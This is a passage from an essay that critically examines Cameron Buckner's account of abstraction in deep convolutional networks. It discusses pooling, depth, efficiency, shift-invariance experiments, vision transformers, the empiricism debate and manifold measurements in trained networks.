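Pooling over positions gives tolerance to small shifts but not to changes in rotation or size, and convolution is not equivariant to those changes either. Goodfellow and colleagues describe extending pooling so that one unit takes the maximum over several different filters. If three filters match a handwritten 5 at three slightly different tilts, the unit responds strongly to a 5 at any of those tilts. Because the filters have separate weights, training can determine which variations the unit ignores.

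Buckner relies on this version when he describes pooling as a way to detect an edge in any orientation. *Deep Learning*, his later overview for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, describes a pooling unit that takes the responses of a vertical-line filter and a horizontal-line filter at the same location and passes on the stronger one. Standard max-pooling treats each feature map separately and pools only over position, so Buckner's description fits a variant of the architecture better than the usual form.

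Pooling across the two filters gives 1 for each of the three bars, A, B and C. The pooled output is good at detecting lines in general, but it no longer distinguishes vertical from horizontal, which the task required. As with the 6s and 9s, whether the extra tolerance helps depends on the task. A network can also group orientations without a special pooling unit. A filter in the next layer adds up its inputs from all the maps below, so one with positive weights on both the vertical and the horizontal map will respond to either kind of line. The distinction between filters that detect features and poolers that leave out detail is therefore less sharp in practice than in Buckner's description, and some successful networks do not use max-pooling at all.

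### Stacking the layers

The next layer treats the pooled maps as a new, smaller image. Suppose the network pools the vertical map over left and right halves, as before, and the horizontal map over top and bottom halves. A second-layer unit can then add the "vertical, left" value to the "horizontal, top" value, with a bias of −1 and a ReLU. It gives 1 only if there is a vertical stroke on the left and a horizontal one near the top, as in the top left corner of a square. A or C alone gives 0.

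The unit gives 1 for a corner whose strokes run along column 1 and row 1, and also for a smaller corner that starts at column 2 and row 2. It needs no separate training for each case because the layer below has already discarded the difference in position. This loss of information also causes errors. If the vertical stroke is at the bottom of column 1 and the horizontal one is at the right end of row 1, the unit still gives 1, even though the strokes do not touch. Smaller pooling windows would reduce such errors but make the unit less tolerant of shifts.

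The corner unit has only two inputs, but its value depends on pixels from most of the image. In the same way, each successive layer of a real network responds to larger regions, although every connection is local. In Buckner's outline, early layers detect lines, later layers combine adjacent lines into angles and angles into figures, and each layer can ignore the variation that the layers below have already handled.

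Goodfellow and colleagues give a simplified network as an illustration. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels goes through 64 filters and then through pooling that keeps one position in four in each direction, which leaves 64 maps of 64 by 64. A second round leaves 64 maps of 16 by 16. The image started as 196,608 numbers and is now 16,384. The final layer gives each of 1,000 categories a score z, which is a weighted sum of those 16,384 numbers, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

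probability of category c = exp(z_c) ÷ Σₖ exp(z_k)

If A's scores in the bar example are its two pooled values, 1 and 0, the probability of "vertical" is 2.718 ÷ 3.718, or about 73 per cent. Training would increase the weights and push the probability closer to 100 per cent.

Buckner leaves the final classifier, which draws boundaries between category manifolds, out of his account of abstraction because many machine learning methods that perform no transformational abstraction use the same component. He focuses on the earlier layers, which make flat boundaries sufficient to separate the manifolds.

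### The efficiency argument

Buckner's explanation of why deep convolutional networks outperform older networks depends heavily on the fact that convolution needs fewer weights. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input, so m inputs and n outputs require m × n weights. If each output depends on only k nearby inputs, the number falls to k × n. If all the outputs also share the same k weights, it falls to k. The vertical filter in the bar example has 16 inputs and 12 outputs. A fully connected layer would need 192 weights, a locally connected layer would need 24, and the convolution needs 2.

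Sharing weights also changes what a network can learn from one example. In a fully connected first layer, training on an image with a bar in column 3 adjusts only the weights attached to the black pixels in that column, which doesn't help the network detect bars in column 1. With a shared filter, the same training improves detection in every column. This part of the argument bears most directly on Problem 1, because it helps explain how a limited number of exemplars can prepare a system for new ones.

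Buckner says that a deep convolutional network can detect edges roughly 60,000 times more efficiently than a traditional three-layer network, citing a worked example from Goodfellow and colleagues. In the example, a filter finds vertical edges in an image 320 pixels wide and 280 high by subtracting from each pixel the value of its left-hand neighbour, which takes 267,960 arithmetic operations. A fully connected layer that does the same thing needs more than eight billion weights and over sixteen billion operations.

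This comparison supports less than Buckner takes from it. Almost all of the eight billion weights are zero, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that a program storing only the nonzero weights would need exactly as many operations as the convolution. Convolution would then save only memory, storing 2 weights instead of 178,640. The example also involves a single layer with no pooling, so it cannot measure the benefit of depth, although *Deep Learning* cites the same figure in a passage about depth. The edge map it produces is also no more tolerant of shifts than the photograph was. Convolution makes it practical to use many filters and layers, but saving memory and computation is not itself a form of abstraction.

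The overview also limits the argument to nuisances with a regular mathematical structure, such as shifts and rotations, which can be combined or undone. Buckner writes that convolutional networks are no more efficient than other neural networks at handling irregular changes, such as one object hiding another or a change in lighting, both of which are common in photographs of furniture.

### What a shallow network could do

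A natural reply to the efficiency argument is that depth adds nothing in principle. George Cybenko (1989) and Kurt Hornik (1991) proved that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy, given enough units. The bar problem does not require depth, since one layer of filters and a simple readout solve it.

Buckner accepts the theorem but denies that it settles the matter. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it puts no practical limit on the number of units. It also does not show that training could find those weights or that the shallow network would run as fast as the deep one.

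The number of units can matter enormously, as a function of a single number shows. Take

T(x) = 2 · max(0, x) − 4 · max(0, x − ½)

which needs two ReLU units. As x goes from 0 to 1, T rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. It folds the interval in the middle, so that 0.3 and 0.7 land on the same point. Feeding the result through T again gives two peaks made of four straight pieces, and each further layer doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers of two units, twenty units in all, produce 1,024 pieces. In a network with one layer, each unit adds at most one bend, so matching this function exactly takes at least 1,023 units.

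Buckner's overview draws on a general analysis of this effect by Guido Montufar and colleagues, who compared it to folding paper. Each fold lines up parts of the input that need the same treatment, so a boundary drawn once in the folded space applies in many places in the original. The number of straight pieces can then grow exponentially with depth. This is a good reason to prefer deep networks for problems with that kind of repetition, but it does not show that recognising chairs is such a problem. It also applies to deep networks without convolution or pooling, so it supports only one of Buckner's three features, depth.

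Buckner acknowledges in his overview that some readers may dismiss all this as "mere efficiency gains", but answers that such gains would decide any evolutionary or behavioural competition in which time and resources are limited. That answer is reasonable for an account of how animals and machines manage to recognise things. It is weaker support for the claim in the 2018 paper that transformational abstraction is a qualitatively distinct form of processing. An enormous shallow network that computed the same outputs as a deep one would be just as tolerant of nuisance variation, so its outputs would be just as abstract by Buckner's definition. It would lack only the deep network's series of increasingly abstract intermediate formats, so the distinctness has to lie in that series.

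### From cat neurons to modern training

The alternation of detecting and pooling comes from neuroscience. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in cats' visual cortex while showing the cats patterns of light. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to a bar or edge at a particular angle and position. Others, called complex cells, responded to the same features but tolerated small changes in position. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell receives input from several simple cells, though later findings have complicated this account.

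In 1979 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built the idea into a network called the Neocognitron. Its "simple" units performed convolutions, and its "complex" units averaged the responses of neighbouring simple units, whereas modern networks usually take the maximum. The network stacked several such pairs of layers, for a total of four to ten layers depending on how one counts. According to Buckner, it outperformed the other networks of its day on handwritten digits, which vary a great deal from one writer to the next. Fukushima set some connections by hand and let the rest adjust to unlabelled images, without using backpropagation.

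Kevin Lang and Geoffrey Hinton applied backpropagation to one-dimensional convolutional networks for time series in 1988, and Yann LeCun and colleagues extended the method to images the next year. Goodfellow and colleagues report that by the end of the 1990s a system developed at AT&T was reading over 10 per cent of all cheques in the United States. Buckner writes that deep convolutional networks all but vanished from the spotlight for more than two decades after the Neocognitron. They did receive little attention in that period, but they were still being used.

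Deeper networks remained difficult to train because the error signal tended to shrink or explode as it passed back through the layers. Backpropagation multiplies the signal at each layer by the slope of the unit's nonlinear function. The S-shaped function that older networks used has a slope of at most ¼, so ten layers reduce the signal to less than a millionth of its size, not counting the effect of the weights. A ReLU has a slope of 1 whenever the unit is active, so an active unit doesn't shrink the signal in this way. In 2006 Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov found that training the middle layers on unlabelled data beforehand gave a better starting point, though engineers later found they could skip this step. Graphics processors supplied the computing power. In 2012 a deep convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won the ImageNet object recognition contest, which began the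 present wave of commercial interest.

Convolutional networks succeeded at a time when most researchers had given up on other networks trained by backpropagation. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that this may simply be because convolutional networks needed less computation, which let researchers run more experiments and adjust their designs. They add that large fully connected networks also perform reasonably on many tasks with modern hardware. This explanation is more modest than Buckner's, and the historical record alone does not show which is right.

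### Chairs in photographs

Buckner's main evidence that these networks can handle a messy category is the 50 to 70 per cent accuracy he reported for chairs in PASCAL VOC 2012. He called this a remarkable achievement that had seemed out of reach until recently.

The percentages are not shares of correct answers, because the contest did not score entries that way. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues) describes three main tasks, all of which include chairs. In classification, a system gives each image a confidence score for whether it contains a chair. The system's own score, called average precision, is high if the images with chairs come near the top when all the images are ranked by confidence. In detection, the system must also draw a box around each chair. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the human annotator's box is more than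 half of the total area that the two boxes cover. In segmentation, the system must assign each pixel to a category or to the background.

Buckner's example of a successful network is the detector from *Faster R-CNN* (2015), which uses one network to propose regions of the image that may contain objects and another to classify them. *Revisiting RCNN* (2018) lists the average precision of four networks of the period for chairs in VOC 2012 detection: 48.6 for Faster R-CNN, 58.0 for R-FCN, 62.9 for SSD and 63.3 for DSSD. Buckner's range therefore probably consists of detection scores.

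Deep networks made their clearest advance in finding the individual chairs in a photograph, and the progress on that task was large. The best chair score in the 2012 contest was 19.5, the lowest best score of any category. Part of the improvement came from extra data, since many networks first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. On classification, the best chair score in 2012 was already 75.4, and the winning system was not a neural network. Everingham and colleagues report that it counted small visual patterns across the image and its regions, passed the counts to a standard classifier, and distinguished sub-categories such as different types of chair. Counting patterns over a region ignores their exact position, much as pooling does, so a shallow method with some tolerance for position could already tell fairly well whether a photograph contained a chair.

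Chairs were also not always the hardest category, contrary to Buckner's claim. In the 2012 classification results, potted plants and bottles scored lower. Of the four detectors, only R-FCN scored lowest on chairs, though chairs were among the bottom three categories for all four. Their low detection scores also have causes unrelated to how abstract the category is. The 1,119 training and validation images with chairs contain 2,906 of them, so chairs often appear in groups. An ImageNet analysis also ranked chairs among the five VOC categories hardest to locate by chance, with a chance score of 1.5 per cent.

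Recognition has improved greatly since then. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) reported a mean of 83.8 across the 20 categories in VOC 2012 detection, ten points above the previous best. The highest score on HyperAI's public leaderboard, *Object Detection On Pascal Voc 2012*, is now 97.2, achieved by InternImage-H, which is built on a form of convolution. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, lists saturation at the 50 per cent overlap criterion as a known limitation of PASCAL VOC.

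*Multi-label Classification with Panoptic Context Aggregation Networks* (2025) compares several systems on the classification task of the 2007 edition. On chairs, a 2016 system scored 64.2, and the paper's own system, which adds information about the surroundings to the output of a convolutional network, scored 84.7. Chairs were still that system's lowest category, and its mean over all 20 was 96.4. Its only other scores below 90 were for bottles, dining tables, sofas and potted plants.

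## Built-in structure and learned structure

Buckner credits the abstraction in deep convolutional networks to three features that engineers choose before training: convolution, pooling and depth. He also counts the networks' success as evidence for empiricism, the view that category representations come mostly from experience. These claims are in some tension. The more of the abstraction engineers build in, the easier it is for a nativist to say that the networks had it from the start, but crediting more of it to training leaves less for the three features to explain. Experiments that remove pooling or most of convolution help to show how much the built-in features and training each contribute.

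### Networks without pooling

Pooling makes a representation more tolerant of small shifts. It also shrinks the feature maps, so that filters in later layers cover more of the image. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) tested the hypothesis that only the shrinking matters for accuracy. A convolution can also shrink the maps if its stride, the number of positions its filter moves at each step, is two instead of one.

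They trained their networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They built three networks with max-pooling, A, B and C, each larger than the last, and then made three altered versions of each. One version dropped the pooling layers and gave the convolution before each of them a stride of two. Another replaced each pooling layer with a new convolution that had a stride of two. Because the extra weights in these new convolutions could improve accuracy by themselves, a control version added extra convolutions but kept the pooling. The table gives the percentage of test photographs that each network got wrong.

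| Network | Max-pooling | Pooling dropped | Extra convolution and pooling (control) | Extra convolution instead of pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.47 | 13.46 | 10.21 | 10.30 |
| B | 10.20 | 10.98 | 9.33 | 9.10 |
| C | 9.74 | 10.19 | 9.31 | 9.08 |

Removing pooling lowered each network's accuracy by up to one percentage point. Networks that replaced pooling with a convolution stayed within a quarter of a point of the controls. On ImageNet, a larger network without max-pooling had an error of 41.2 per cent with about a sixth as many weights as Krizhevsky's 2012 network, which had an error of 40.7 per cent.

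Springenberg and colleagues describe the replacement as a way of learning the pooling operation. One convolution followed by a ReLU cannot compute a maximum, but adding another layer makes it possible, because max(a, b) = max(0, a − b) + b. The networks in the table ended by averaging each category's score over the remaining positions, so even the versions without pooling layers pooled over position once. The experiment measured accuracy, which a network might achieve without being tolerant.

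### Tolerance before and after training

Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, measured tolerance directly. They laid a grid of 25 control points over each ImageNet photograph, moved every point at random by up to 10 pixels in each direction, and stretched the rest of the image smoothly to fit. A person would probably still give the distorted photograph the same label. For each layer they then calculated

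sensitivity = d(r(x), r(τ(x))) ÷ median of d(r(x), r(y))

Here r(x) is the layer's activity for image x, τ(x) is the distorted copy, y is another image chosen at random, and d is a distance that depends on the angle between two vectors. This is nearly the ratio R from the definition of abstraction, but with random images instead of images from other categories.

Before training, networks with max-pooling were less sensitive to distortion than networks that used convolutions with a stride of two. After training, the two kinds were almost equally sensitive at each layer. Training had made the networks with pooling more sensitive, so pooling had initially given them more tolerance than the task required. Five ways of shrinking the feature maps gave the same result on CIFAR-10, including one that kept only the top left value of every block of four.

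Networks without pooling become tolerant largely by learning smooth filters, in which neighbouring weights are similar. Suppose a row of an image contains one bright pixel. A filter with weights 0, 4, 0 gives 4 when the pixel is under its centre and 0 when the pixel is one place to the side. A filter with weights 1, 2, 1 gives 2 and 1, so a small shift changes its response less. Ruderman and colleagues found that blurring the random filters of untrained networks made the networks more stable. They also trained networks on tasks in which each category consisted of distorted copies of one handwritten digit, and the networks learned smoother filters when the distortion was stronger.

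When trained on random labels, the architectures no longer converged on a similar pattern of stability across the layers, and each kept its own. A network's design therefore influences its tolerance, but real categories in the training data can override that influence.

These results count against pooling between layers as the explanation of tolerance, but not against convolution, which every network used. All the networks also averaged over positions before the final classifier. Ruderman and colleagues measured only average changes under random distortion, and a network that is stable on average can still fail on particular images.

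### A shift of one pixel

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) measured how often that happens. They tested six trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they moved the edges of a crop diagonally by a pixel. In another, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels long, placed it somewhere on a black background and then moved it by a pixel. People can hardly see the difference in either test, but the network's answer changed for up to 30 per cent of the photographs. For three networks from one software library, the rate was 6 to 7 per cent with the crops and 18 to 20 per cent on the black background.

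The trouble comes from the stride. If every filter moves one pixel at a time, shifting an object shifts each feature map by the same amount, so the sum over a whole map stays the same, even for an object absent from the training images. But if the network keeps only every second position, a filter that responds only when a part is exactly under its centre will detect the part on even pixels and miss it on odd ones. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the six networks, the strides multiply to about 60 pixels, so the sum is guaranteed to stay the same for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

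Blurring a map before discarding positions should help, and pooling can do some of this blurring, but Azulay and Weiss show why it may not be enough. The sequences 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 differ by a shift of one place. Blurring them with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 gives 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 and 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0. Keeping every second value leaves 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0. The shift hasn't changed the total, which is 8 for both. But if the network then lets through only values above 5, nothing remains of the first sequence and a 6 remains of the second. The thresholds that follow each convolution can therefore undo what the pooling achieved. In Azulay and Weiss's tests, networks with added blurring still changed their answer about 15 per cent of the time when the photographs were much smaller than those used in training.

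Depth did not help with one-pixel shifts either. Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the activity of different layers. With early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the classifier's answer less than 5 per cent of the time, and the rate rose in deeper layers. This does not show that early layers are more abstract, because a function that ignores its input never changes its answer either. Still, the finding conflicts with the idea that each layer tolerates every important nuisance variation better than the layer below it.

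These networks were trained on randomly placed crops, which should have taught them to ignore position. They learned to do so mainly for photographs that resembled the training set. They almost never changed their answer when such a photograph was shifted, but did so nearly 30 per cent of the time for the least typical photographs. Azulay and Weiss attribute this to photographers' habits. Nearly all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the middle, so a network can fit them while tolerating only a narrow range of positions and sizes. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports that, for handwritten digits, adding altered copies of the training images improved tolerance to shifts more than any choice of architecture did.

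Azulay and Weiss also trained a network with no stride above one on CIFAR-10. It was perfectly invariant to shifts and classified about 80 per cent of photographs correctly, roughly the same as a similar network without this invariance. Perfect invariance therefore brought no gain on a standard test, though the test photographs were probably framed in much the same way as the training photographs.

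Building in tolerance to shifts in position does not guarantee tolerance to other changes in an image. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes convolutional networks that average each feature map over all positions before the final step. This averaging made them much more robust to shifts, but no more robust to rotating images by 20 degrees or shrinking them to 90% of their size.

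### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no pooling between layers and very little convolution. It cuts an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, turns each patch into a vector, and adds a learned code for the patch's place in the image. Each layer then updates every patch by an operation called self-attention:

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The new vector yᵢ for patch i is a weighted average of vectors vⱼ computed from all the patches. The weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 and depend on a learned comparison between patches i and j. A patch can therefore draw on any part of the image from the first layer on, whereas a convolution uses only a small neighbourhood.

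Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that cutting an image into patches is itself a convolution, with a filter and stride both as wide as the patch. Because of this stride and the positional encodings, a vision transformer has no built-in tolerance of shifts by a pixel or two. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) uses a vision transformer on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. Adding copies of the grids at different sizes to the training data raised the score by 6.2 points. The paper suggests that the gain was large because the architecture also has little or no built-in tolerance of changes in size.

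Tolerance of shifts can come from a large and varied training set instead. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop of each photograph by one pixel, as a slight turn of the camera would, and checked whether several kinds of network still predicted the same category. In a stricter test, they looked up the most similar photograph among 1,300 others of the same category and checked whether a shift changed the match. The table gives the percentage of cases with no change.

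| Network | Same category | Same nearest photograph | Same nearest photograph after the worst one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 94.5 | 76.0 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional, newer) | 97.9 | 86.3 | 65.6 |
| AFC (convolutional, redesigned for shifts) | 99.1 | 96.5 | 89.8 |
| Plain vision transformer | not given | 71.0 | 37.2 |
| open-CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 94.4 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
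| DINOv2 (trained without labels) | 97.6 | 84.8 | 62.4 |

The plain transformer was the least stable network in the table. DINOv2, a transformer trained on far more images, was more stable than ResNet50 and almost as stable as the best ordinary convolutional network. More training data can evidently make up for much of the missing structure. But AFC, whose designers had modified it to be invariant when pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the other, was clearly more stable than all of them. The nearest-photograph test is stricter than Buckner's account requires, because every candidate belongs to the right category, and changing from one golf ball to another doesn't harm a representation of golf balls.

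Michaeli and Soudry restored the missing structure in a transformer called XCiT by rebuilding it so that shifts pass through its layers cleanly. The original gave the same answer after a random shift for 91.4 per cent of photographs, and the rebuilt version did so for 99.5 per cent. The original classified 70.9 per cent of photographs correctly under all 169 small shifts tested, compared with 81.3 per cent for the rebuilt version. As with the CIFAR-10 network, a large gain in shift tolerance did not improve ordinary accuracy. On unshifted photographs, the original scored 82.0 per cent and the rebuilt version 81.8. The rebuilt version took 487 hours to train instead of 69.

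Transformers learn some kinds of tolerance more readily than others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a very small transformer to recognise objects given as sets of points in space, together with altered copies of each object. It learned to ignore shifts and changes of size from a few copies. Rotations took more copies, and combinations of these changes were harder still. On a separate set of made-up shapes, it had the most difficulty with stretches that alter angles. They also trained the network on small changes and tested it on changes beyond that range, and much of the tolerance carried over. The accuracy of a simpler network called DeepSets fell almost to chance on the larger shifts.

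Architecture matters even for tolerance to rotation, which the network had to learn. Self-attention compares two points xᵢ and xⱼ by a score of the form xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix. If training makes B a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, which rotation does not change. This form of comparison made the tolerance easy to learn. After training on 16 rotated copies of each object, the network's attention weights for new objects hardly changed under rotation. The result may not transfer fully to photographs, because turning a chair hides some of its parts from the camera, whereas the network still receives every point in a rotated set.

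The carry-over to larger changes also differs from what Azulay and Weiss found with photographs, where networks trained on altered copies mostly learned to tolerate the alterations used in training. How far learned tolerance extends therefore seems to depend on the kind of input and the architecture as well as the training data.

### A family of poolers

In a footnote to the 2018 paper, Buckner cites Springenberg and colleagues and calls the need for max-pooling controversial. He replies that biologically relevant networks must somehow combine the responses of several filters, and that max-pooling is "perhaps only one possible technique in a family of implementations". Average pooling belongs to this family, and on a generous reading so do strided convolutions, smooth filters and self-attention.

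The reply protects his account from the experiments but weakens the claim about architecture. Max-pooling is a definite operation that anyone can look for in a network's design. But researchers may have to train a network and measure its tolerance to learn whether it combines responses in the right way. If every process that produces tolerance counts as a member of the family, saying that networks are tolerant because they contain such a process explains very little.

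It also blurs the contrast with older networks. A fully connected network can have smooth weights if training produces them, so a member of the family could in principle appear in the shallow networks of the 1980s. Depth and the alternation of weighted sums and nonlinear steps remain distinctive, and transformers share both. Convolution is still important as an efficient way of handling position. But the evidence from Ruderman and colleagues suggests that the architecture explains how easily a network learns to be tolerant better than it explains how tolerant the network becomes.

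### Priors and labels

Built-in structure poses a different kind of problem for the argument about empiricism. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, describes modern networks as having specialised components that promote particular inductive biases, or tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others. Statisticians call a learner's starting assumptions a prior. Enough data can override a weak prior, but an infinitely strong one rules out some possibilities whatever the data.

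Convolution is an infinitely strong prior. A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer in which most weights must be zero and the rest must repeat from one position to the next. In the bar example, this rule fixes 168 of the 192 weights at zero and ties the other 24 to two values. Buckner accepts this description and applies it to pooling too. He writes that convolution and pooling together express the assumption that a feature's exact pose or location is irrelevant to an object's category.

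A nativist can reply that this assumption is knowledge about the visible world, which the network has before training. In Marcus's formula it would count towards r or k, both of which he takes empiricists to set to zero.

The labels also provide human help. People who already have the idea of a chair have decided that armchairs and bar stools belong together and have sorted thousands of photographs accordingly. The network avoids the difficulty that Tillas raised about chalk and snow only because these people have done the grouping.

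Buckner answers that the priors are domain-general. Nothing in a convolution refers to chairs or faces, and most categories share the same sources of irrelevant variation. His best example is the board game Go. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used deep convolutional networks to choose promising moves and a conventional search to look ahead. With the search switched off, the networks still won 85 per cent of games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated more than 100,000 games per turn. Many patterns in Go keep their significance when rotated, reflected or slightly shifted, so the priors that suit photographs also suit the board. Critics such as Marcus object that AlphaGo received the board in symbolic form, with part of the work already done. Buckner thinks this shows that the method is not limited to sight and hearing.

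Convolution is domain-general in the sense that it works across categories, but not in the sense that it works equally well on every input. It assumes that nearby values belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. Scrambling the pixels of every photograph in the same way would make these assumptions false, but it would destroy no information, and a fully connected network would learn exactly as well as before. Convolution is therefore more general than a face detector and less general than a memory that can store any experience.

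Vision transformers are a better example for the empiricist than convolutional networks. Engineers designed the transformer for language and later applied it to images, so its built-in assumptions are less specific to vision. But vision transformers need more experience, and some train on billions of images. An empiricist about human minds would have to show that people's experience is rich enough to make up for weaker built-in assumptions. Transformers also weaken Buckner's case that convolution and pooling explain abstraction, even though they support his empiricism better than convolutional networks do.

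### Learning without labels

DINOv2 bears on the objection about labels because it was trained without any. Methods of this sort typically train a network to give similar representations to different crops of the same image. Shifman and Weiss used labels only to train a linear classifier on top of the finished network. The classifier was right on 84.1 per cent of a sample of ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.7 per cent for ResNet50 and 83.5 per cent for ConvNeXt-L, but the comparison is uneven because DINOv2 learned from many more images. A linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries, so DINOv2 must already have separated the categories before any labels were used. This part of the process therefore does not require human sorting, at least for the categories in ImageNet.

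People still influence the outcome in less obvious ways. Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*, note that many methods without labels rely on a particular choice of image alterations, above all crops, and that the resulting networks are not guaranteed to be invariant to others. Of Ericsson and Gouk's two networks, one came to ignore colour and the other pose, because they were trained with different alterations. By choosing the alterations, an engineer in effect decides which differences the network should ignore. This still gives the network much less information than labels would, because the rule that two crops of one picture belong together doesn't mention any category. An animal might get something similar from experience, as its eyes move across a stationary object.

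The photographs are another source of human influence. Someone chose to photograph each terrier and centered it in the frame, so the images reflect what people find worth picking out. Images from a camera worn by a child moving around would be a fairer test of what can be learned from experience alone.

### The domain-general modular architecture

Buckner's later work extends the empiricist claim from perception to the rest of the mind. In his 2022 blog post *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination*, he introduced "the new empiricist DoGMA", which stands for domain-general modular architecture. On this view, engineers should give a system modules that correspond to general mental faculties and let it extract abstract concepts from experience, rather than program those concepts in by hand for particular domains. The abstract of his 2023 talk *Moderate Empiricism and Deep Learning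 Research* lists perception, memory, imagination, attention and empathy as examples of such faculties.

Buckner uses deep convolutional networks to model perception only. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, he pairs memory with the medieval philosopher Ibn Sina, imagination with Hume, attention with William James, and social understanding with Adam Smith and Sophie de Grouchy. Convolutional networks have less to account for in this wider theory, because other modules can handle whatever perception cannot. The theory also allows much innate structure, so long as each piece serves many domains, which makes the distinction between a general faculty and a specialised system even more important.

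Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, place the DoGMA between two extremes, the views of the computer scientist Richard Sutton and the nativist philosopher Jerry Fodor. Sutton argues in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that very general learning algorithms and plenty of data are enough. The DoGMA is closer to Sutton's view but combines several general algorithms, where he would use one.

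They admire much of the book but complain that Buckner never states the DoGMA formally. He discusses Marcus's formula without saying where his own view fits into it. They think he should have placed the DoGMA within such a framework or, more probably, developed a new one, so that researchers could derive and test predictions. Without this, they argue, it is hard to evaluate how well the DoGMA applies to AI systems. They find the omission especially unfortunate because they suspect that his position is subtler than those that have been stated formally.

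The reviewers also doubt that the history of philosophy gives engineers much guidance. Buckner finds in Ibn Sina a model that processes sensory information in stages, into increasingly abstract formats, but Rushing and Herrmann reply that machine learning researchers already know this is a good strategy. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on the book, separates the claim that deep networks, suitably arranged and trained, can explain a wide range of human and animal faculties from the claim that those networks fit what the historical empiricists proposed fairly closely. Either claim could be false while the other is true, and the experiments on pooling and shifts are relevant only to the first.

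The request for a formal statement seems reasonable, and the experiments suggest what one might look like. One could train networks with and without a piece of built-in structure, such as shared weights, in many domains, and record how many examples each network needs to reach a given accuracy. The structure would be domain-general to the extent that it reduces the number of examples needed across domains such as faces, furniture, speech and Go, and domain-specific if it does so only for faces. Shared weights would probably do well on photographs and sound but badly on a table of medical records, where the order of the columns is arbitrary. Generality would then be a matter of degree, and the DoGMA would have to specify how widely a module must help before it counts as a faculty.

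## Features and manifolds found inside trained networks

If Buckner's outline is right, the layers of a trained network should progress from edges through shapes to whole objects and tolerate more variation in the input as they do. Researchers have checked this by measuring the geometry of whole layers and by examining single units and the weights between them. The geometric measurements test his account more directly, because he defines abstraction by comparing formats, and a format is the joint activity of many units.

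### Capacity, radius and dimension

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured how many categories a layer can keep apart. They ran images from one ImageNet category, such as giant pandas, through a network and treated a layer's responses as a cloud of points, a sample of the category manifold. Suppose a layer has N units and the images come from P categories. Give each category a random label, plus or minus, and look for a flat boundary with every image from the plus categories on one side and every image from the minus categories on the other. Such a boundary almost always exists when P is small and almost never when P is large. The change is abrupt. If it happens at P* categories, the layer's classification capacity is

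α = P* ÷ N

If all images of pandas produced the same activity, and likewise for every other category, the capacity would be 2 categories per unit. The 4,096 units that Cohen and colleagues sampled from each layer could then handle about 8,192 categories. If the images in a category had no more in common than random points, the capacity would be 2 ÷ M, where M is the number of images per category. With 100 images per category, the capacity would be 0.02, or about 82 categories for the same units.

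Real categories fall between these extremes, and their capacity depends on the shape of their manifolds. The radius measures how far a category's points spread relative to the distance between the centres of different categories, so it resembles the ratio R from the definition of abstraction. The dimension measures how many independent directions the points spread in. Cohen and colleagues calculate both from the points where a boundary touches a manifold. A boundary between vases and cabbages may touch the vase manifold at one point, and a boundary between vases and birdhouses at another, so they average over many boundaries. Random groups of categories are also harder to separate with a flat boundary if many categories have centres in similar directions.

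### Changes with depth and training

In AlexNet, Krizhevsky's 2012 network, the radius fell steadily from above 1.4 at the pixels to 0.8 in the last layer before the classifier, and the dimension fell from above 80 to about 20. Random points would have a radius of about 1.46, so in pixel space the photographs of a category are scattered almost at random. Cohen and colleagues measure a manifold's total extent as the radius times the square root of the dimension, which fell from roughly 12.5 to 3.6. Categories therefore shrank relative to the distances between them, as Buckner's definition requires.

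These figures come from the 10% of images in each category that AlexNet scored highest, which could make the network look better than it is. But when Cohen and colleagues used all roughly 1,000 images per category, the improvement over randomly grouped images was even larger. They found similar patterns in two deeper networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

Nearly all of this improvement in capacity came from training, since the same architecture with random weights improved capacity very little from the first layer to the last. Ruderman and colleagues had found that untrained networks with pooling already tolerate small distortions, but grouping different pandas together is much harder than tolerating a slightly stretched picture of one panda.

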